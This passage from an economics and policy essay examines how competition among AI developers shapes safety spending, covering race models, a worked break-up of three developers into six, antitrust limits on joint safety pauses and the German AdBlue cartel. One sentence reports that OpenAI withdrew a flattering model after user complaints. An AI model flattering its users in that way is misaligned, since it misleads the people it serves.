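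*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar contrast. In an ordinary model of research, safety testing is a fixed cost or a delay, and the worst outcome is a lost investment and some damage to the firm's reputation. In a race to AGI, testing helps determine whether the winner makes a fortune or everyone is ruined. Both kinds of testing may meet the official definition of research, but a firm could still treat them very differently.

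But much of the disagreement remains even when safety spending is kept in one category, because the results also depend on other assumptions. In the first race, adding teams can raise or lower the danger, depending on what the teams know about themselves. Extra resources help when two firms compete and hurt when six do. In the release example, both firms wait if the first to release keeps 60% of the market, but both rush if it keeps 80%.

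Gan tried to calculate how much of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule comes from the race for first place, and how much from each developer ignoring the harm its speed does to the others. The split depends on which cause one removes first. On average across the two orders, the race for first place accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% scenario and 44% in a milder one with a 25% risk.

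Determining how large the advantage of being first is, therefore, is at least as important as deciding which category safety spending belongs to. That advantage also matters for spillovers, which discourage safety research but can slow a race. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Choi and colleagues likewise suggest supporting openly available models, which would weaken the advantage of being first. Real publication is slower and less complete than Gan assumes, and foreign rivals would also read it.

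The models' results also differ partly because "more competition" means different things in them. It can mean more teams, the same resources divided among more firms, two firms that stop coordinating, or more customers for a single developer. Anyone using one of these results in a merger case should first check that the merger changes the same thing the model varies.

These models mostly omit the main argument from banking, the franchise-value hypothesis that competition leaves firms with less future profit to protect. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, the prize never shrinks, and in the main model of Choi and colleagues, two firms share what a monopolist would earn. Competition does reduce profits in Tsoy's model, but no firm can fail because of an accident. The models therefore give little reason to accept or reject the hypothesis.

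These models show what would follow if developers behaved as assumed. Nobody has yet used data on real developers to test which assumptions hold.

| Model | What safety is | What it costs | Who bears the harm | Effect of more competition | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A lower chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster | A worse position in the race | Every team | Usually more danger, but less if teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot | Risk control, but only for safety that doesn't help a team win |
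| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources that a firm keeps back from speed | A later arrival and a lower chance of being first | Every firm | More danger when more firms share the same resources | Risk control |
| Gan | Time for safety knowledge to build up | Delay and a smaller chance of the prize | Every developer | Faster racing if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same | Risk control |
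| Choi and colleagues | Waiting and testing before release | Early sales and market share | The firm up to its liability, and society beyond that | Release too early, or too little early release for the firms' joint profit | Risk control, with spillovers like those of research |
| Tsoy | Training data that makes accidents rarer | An upfront payment | The firms that use the model | Less training by each of those firms, though more than maximises industry profit; more by the provider | Product quality, with a fixed cost like that of research |
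| Laufer and colleagues | A feature that raises revenue | An upfront payment by the developer, the specialist or both | Both companies, through lost revenue | Not in the model | Product quality |

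## What the category settles and what it leaves open

An economist who wants to know how a merger would affect AI safety could argue as follows:

1. Safety spending belongs to one category: risk control, product quality or research.
2. Competition has a stable effect on spending in each category.
3. That effect carries over to AI developers.

If all three premises are true, choosing the category settles most of the question. Someone who chose risk control could trust the evidence from banks, set aside the evidence from hospitals and patents, and predict what a break-up would do. If any premise is false, the prediction may still be right, but the category doesn't justify it.

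### Does safety spending belong to one category?

The best argument for a single category is that a company has one budget and one set of owners. A very valuable company may spend money on customers' trust, regulators' goodwill and a research lead for the same reason, to protect its future profits (its franchise value). On this view, spending on product quality and research also protects franchise value, so all safety spending is risk control.

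To predict how a new rival will affect safety spending, an economist needs to know how it changes the return on each kind of spending. The return on a research project falls if rivals can copy the result, while the return on guarding model weights doesn't. Companies also use more than one category when they describe their safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes safety as something AI companies should compete on, which makes it product quality. It also compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, which makes evaluation risk control.

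A defender of the argument can instead apply it to each kind of spending separately, using evidence from risk control for weight security and evidence from other kinds of research for alignment research. This seems right, but it produces six predictions that have to be added up, instead of one.

### Does competition have a stable effect within each category?

A firm with less to lose takes less care, and a firm with fewer sales earns less from a fixed cost. These mechanisms are simple and don't depend on what the firm makes, so they ought to work in any industry.

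The evidence within each category is mixed. Competition seems to help in some studies of banks, hospitals and innovation and to do harm in others, so an economist who has picked a category still has to choose between conflicting results.

The usual reply is that the results conflict for good reasons, and New York garages and English hospitals support this. Both cases concern product quality, and the government fixed the price in both. Competition led garages to pass cars that polluted too much, but it led hospitals to save more patients. The effects differed because a bad hospital harms its own patients, while a lenient garage gives drivers what they want and the exhaust harms other people.

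This explanation works, but it depends on who bears the loss and what buyers want, not on the category. For research, the explanation similarly depends on whether the cost grows with sales and whether rivals can copy the result. Someone who knows the answers to those four questions learns little more from the category, except which literature to read first. The four questions don't cover how close the race is, which determined the outcome in several of the models of AI competition.

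### Do the findings carry over to AI?

AI developers behave like other firms in some respects. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model after users complained, as a carmaker might recall a car with an annoying fault. Developers also guard their most valuable asset and warn investors that caution may reduce their sales.

The settings studied differ most from AI development where the stakes are highest, because the accidents that people fear most from AI haven't happened. The studies can suggest how people respond to incentives, but they provide very little evidence of how large the response would be at an AI developer.

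They also mostly leave out employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few did, he says, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If this is common, developers compete on safety for researchers as well as customers, and researchers can see much more of a developer's safety work than customers can. A merger, even if it raised profits, would then weaken this competitive pressure because researchers would have fewer employers to choose from.

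The evidence for this is one executive's assessment of their own strategy. The claim is still plausible, because good researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But the effect could go the other way if researchers mainly want to join whichever company is ahead.

### Three developers become six

The mechanisms can at least be applied to one case. Three equal AI developers sell identical services, and a regulator splits each of them in two. As in the earlier research example, a developer would make $120 per unit if almost none were sold, and the price falls by $1 for every million units sold.

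| | Three developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales of each | 30 million units | 17 million units |
| Margin on each unit | $30 | $17 |
| Yearly profit of each | $900 million | $294 million |
| Yearly sales of all together | 90 million units | 103 million units |

Customers gain from the lower price. The six kinds of safety spending would probably change as follows:

| Spending | Likely change at each developer | Mechanism | Confidence |
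|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave | Little change for faults that customers notice; less work on expensive improvements | Customers can leave more easily, but fewer sales pay for the training | Low |
| Testing before release | Less | The cost is fixed, and a rival is more likely to release first | Moderate |
| Guarding model weights | Somewhat less | Each developer has less future profit to protect | Moderate |
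| Monitoring use | Less in total; about the same per conversation, or slightly laxer | The cost follows sales, but customers who dislike the checks have more alternatives | Low |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Less | Fewer sales pay for it, and more of the benefit goes to rivals | Fairly high |
| Delaying or restricting a release | Less | Waiting is more likely to cost a developer its lead | Fairly high if the six stay close together |

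The earlier formula for risk control gives a rough estimate of the effect on weight security. If the profits last and investors discount them at 10% a year, each developer's franchise value falls from $9 billion to $2.9 billion. Each then spends $34 million on protection instead of $45 million, and its chance of a fatal theft rises from 0.11% to 0.34%. The six together spend about 50% more than the three did, yet the chance that at least one of them has such a theft rises from 0.3% to 2%. A real split might be worse at first, because both halves of a company would probably keep a copy of the same weights, and a thief would need to steal only one.

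Monitoring has a similar problem even if nobody lowers their standards. If an attacker tries every developer in turn, and each developer stops the attacker four times out of five, the attacker gets past at least one of three developers 49% of the time, and at least one of six 74% of the time. To keep the risk at 49%, each of the six would have to stop the attacker 89% of the time. These figures assume that the defences fail independently and that the developers don't warn one another. Sharing the names of banned users would help a good deal.

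Research is worth much less to each developer after the split from three developers to six. If a developer keeps the result secret, a project that cuts harm by $1 a unit is worth $46 million to it before the split and $30 million after, so a project costing $40 million goes ahead only before the split. If everyone can use the result, each developer gains $15 million before the split and $5 million after.

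If each rival has a 10% chance of releasing a comparable model in any given month, a developer that waits a month has a 19% chance of being overtaken with two rivals and a 41% chance with five. But if the split left one successor with most of the computing power and the best staff, that company might feel safe enough to wait.

### Adding up the changes

Whether total spending rises or falls also depends on the mix of monitoring and fixed costs. In a separate example, the three developers spend $300 million on safety between them, and each of the six successors spends 55% less on fixed costs than each original developer did. Monitoring spending grows with total sales. Total spending rises to $319 million if monitoring was two-thirds of the original budget, but falls to $294 million if it was one-third.

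The total is also a poor measure of danger, because whose efforts matter depends on the harm. One careless developer is enough for a model to be stolen or recklessly released, so for those harms the least careful of the six developers matters most, and spending by the other five does little to compensate.

Alignment research is different because one success may be enough if other laboratories can use it. If each of three laboratories has a 20% chance of finding a method that everyone needs, the chance that at least one finds it is 49%. Splitting them into six smaller laboratories would raise that chance if each had more than about an 11% chance of success. A split could therefore help even if it made each laboratory less likely to succeed, provided that the smaller ones tried different ideas and published what they found.

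Someone who worries most about theft, misuse and hasty releases therefore has a fairly good reason to oppose the split, while someone who thinks the main danger is that nobody knows how to align a very capable model has less reason to oppose it and might favor it. Faults that customers notice give no strong reason either way. These people disagree about where the largest harms will come from, and choosing a category for safety spending doesn't resolve that disagreement.

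### Different remedies for different categories

The category is more useful for choosing a remedy, because firms spend too little on each kind of safety for a different reason.

A developer may neglect its own risk because it has too little to lose. The natural remedies are insurance, minimum assets and supervision, but insurance can make the neglect worse because an insured developer bears less of the loss. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this effect. The insurer can charge careless developers more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But insurers competing for customers have sometimes charged too little for the risk. Trout therefore favors requiring insurance only for catastrophes, with one specialized insurer covering a few large developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up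 an insurer that covers only that developer. The proposal depends on there being little competition between insurers.

Supervision doesn't require pricing the risk. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether a developer was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

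For product quality, the usual problem is that customers can't see what they are buying. Certification can show them, and liability gives the firm a reason to be careful even if they never find out. But Daughety and Reinganum show that liability can reduce safety when harm grows faster than use. If a customer who uses q units of a service suffers q² dollars of harm, ten units cause $100 of harm, and the tenth adds almost $20. A customer who has to bear the harm will pay about $20 less for each of the ten units, which costs the seller about $200. A seller that pays compensation loses only $100, so it would rather be liable. Without liability, and at the same level of sales, it makes the service safer than is worth the cost.

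Research needs subsidies or joint projects, because firms can't collect most of its value. In the three-developer market, a shared result is worth $45 million to the developers together, so they would fund a joint project costing $40 million. The six successors would not fund it, because they would gain only $30 million together, although the result is worth $118 million when their customers' gains are included. A grant of $11 million would make the project worthwhile for them. A regulator that broke up the industry might therefore have to fund research that the larger firms would have funded themselves.

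None of these remedies works well for delays that protect only outsiders. A government has to make developers liable to those outsiders or require the delays by law.

### Researching together and holding back together

The category begins to matter for antitrust law when competitors undertake joint projects. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including plain agreements to limit output.

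Antitrust law is more lenient toward research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures. Companies that notify the government of a venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of the usual triple damages. A comment by the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, lists joint research and coordinated safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that often help competition.

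Companies that agree to compete less, citing safety, can expect much less sympathy from courts. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law.

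Two developers that together invent a test for virus-making skills are probably doing research. If they also agree that neither will sell a model until it passes, they may be limiting output, although the test and the motive are the same. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test stops work on it and tells the others, which then stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself and much greater if they sign a contract with each other. If each signs separately with a shared auditor, the risk is in between. The features that would keep developers to a pause, such as binding promises and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

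Companies have little official guidance on how far antitrust law lets them cooperate with competitors. The government withdrew its general guidelines on such cooperation at the end of the Biden administration, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responds to a request for views on replacing them. The uncertainty may already discourage useful work. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, they limited it to models that were already public, and the International Center for Law & Economics relays a suggestion that antitrust worries may hold back joint work on unreleased ones. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers. But commercial secrecy would also explain why a company keeps its unreleased models from a rival, and blaming the lawyers may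 be an excuse.

### How German carmakers' cooperation became collusion

A European case shows how joint engineering can turn into an agreement to hold quality back. Many diesel cars spray their exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that helps remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can use more of the liquid between refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical discussions about these systems. According to the European Commission, they coordinated tank sizes and how far a car could drive between refills, and told each other how much AdBlue they assumed their cars would use.

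In July 2021 the Commission decided that this was a cartel. In a statement carried by EU Reporter, Commissioner Margrethe Vestager said the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about $1 billion. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, as McHugh and Cassert reported for the Associated Press.

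It was the first time the Commission had treated collusion over technical development, without any price-fixing or sharing out of markets, as a cartel. The legal publisher Wolters Kluwer quotes Vestager as saying the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". The Commission dropped an allegation about filters for petrol cars because the evidence was too weak, and its decision covers only the conduct over AdBlue, not the companies' other joint work on the same systems.

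Much of the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to people who aren't buying the car, so customers may not have punished the carmakers for a small tank. Even so, each carmaker might have offered more if it hadn't known the others wouldn't. AI developers could do something similar if they met to write a shared safety standard and came to treat it as the most any of them would do.

The carmakers agreed to do less to protect the public, whereas AI developers that agreed to pause development would be trying to do more. An economist would care a great deal about that difference. An American court might not, because both agreements limit what companies develop, and the engineers also said they were protecting the public.

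### The lawsuit over a slowdown

That question came up in practice in September 2026, when Amodei called on AI companies in his essay to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued.

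Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the subscribers' argument that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. In effect, the subscribers treat capability as product quality and the slowdown as an agreement to supply less of it. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The weak point in their case is probably the claim that an agreement existed. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything, and Felstead notes that this part of the law doesn't apply without an agreement.

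Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting the work. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different work. Under existing law, developers can publish safety methods and probably test models together, but agreeing on how fast to develop new models is legally much riskier.

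A waiver had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration was less friendly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while also asking for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect the companies already in front, even if they have sound engineering reasons to talk to one another, as the German carmakers did.

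Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that weighing safety against lost competition is beyond the agencies' expertise, and that the engineers' case may forbid it. Another preferred to regulate AI directly, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. A third pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that limit competition. The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts, so their views may not be typical of antitrust lawyers.

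Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that made developers stop when a model crossed a specified threshold of danger, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A law would also depend less on the number of developers. If three developers agreed to a voluntary pause, there would be three pairs of rivals checking on each other. With six there would be fifteen pairs, and each developer would have more reason to suspect that someone was cheating.
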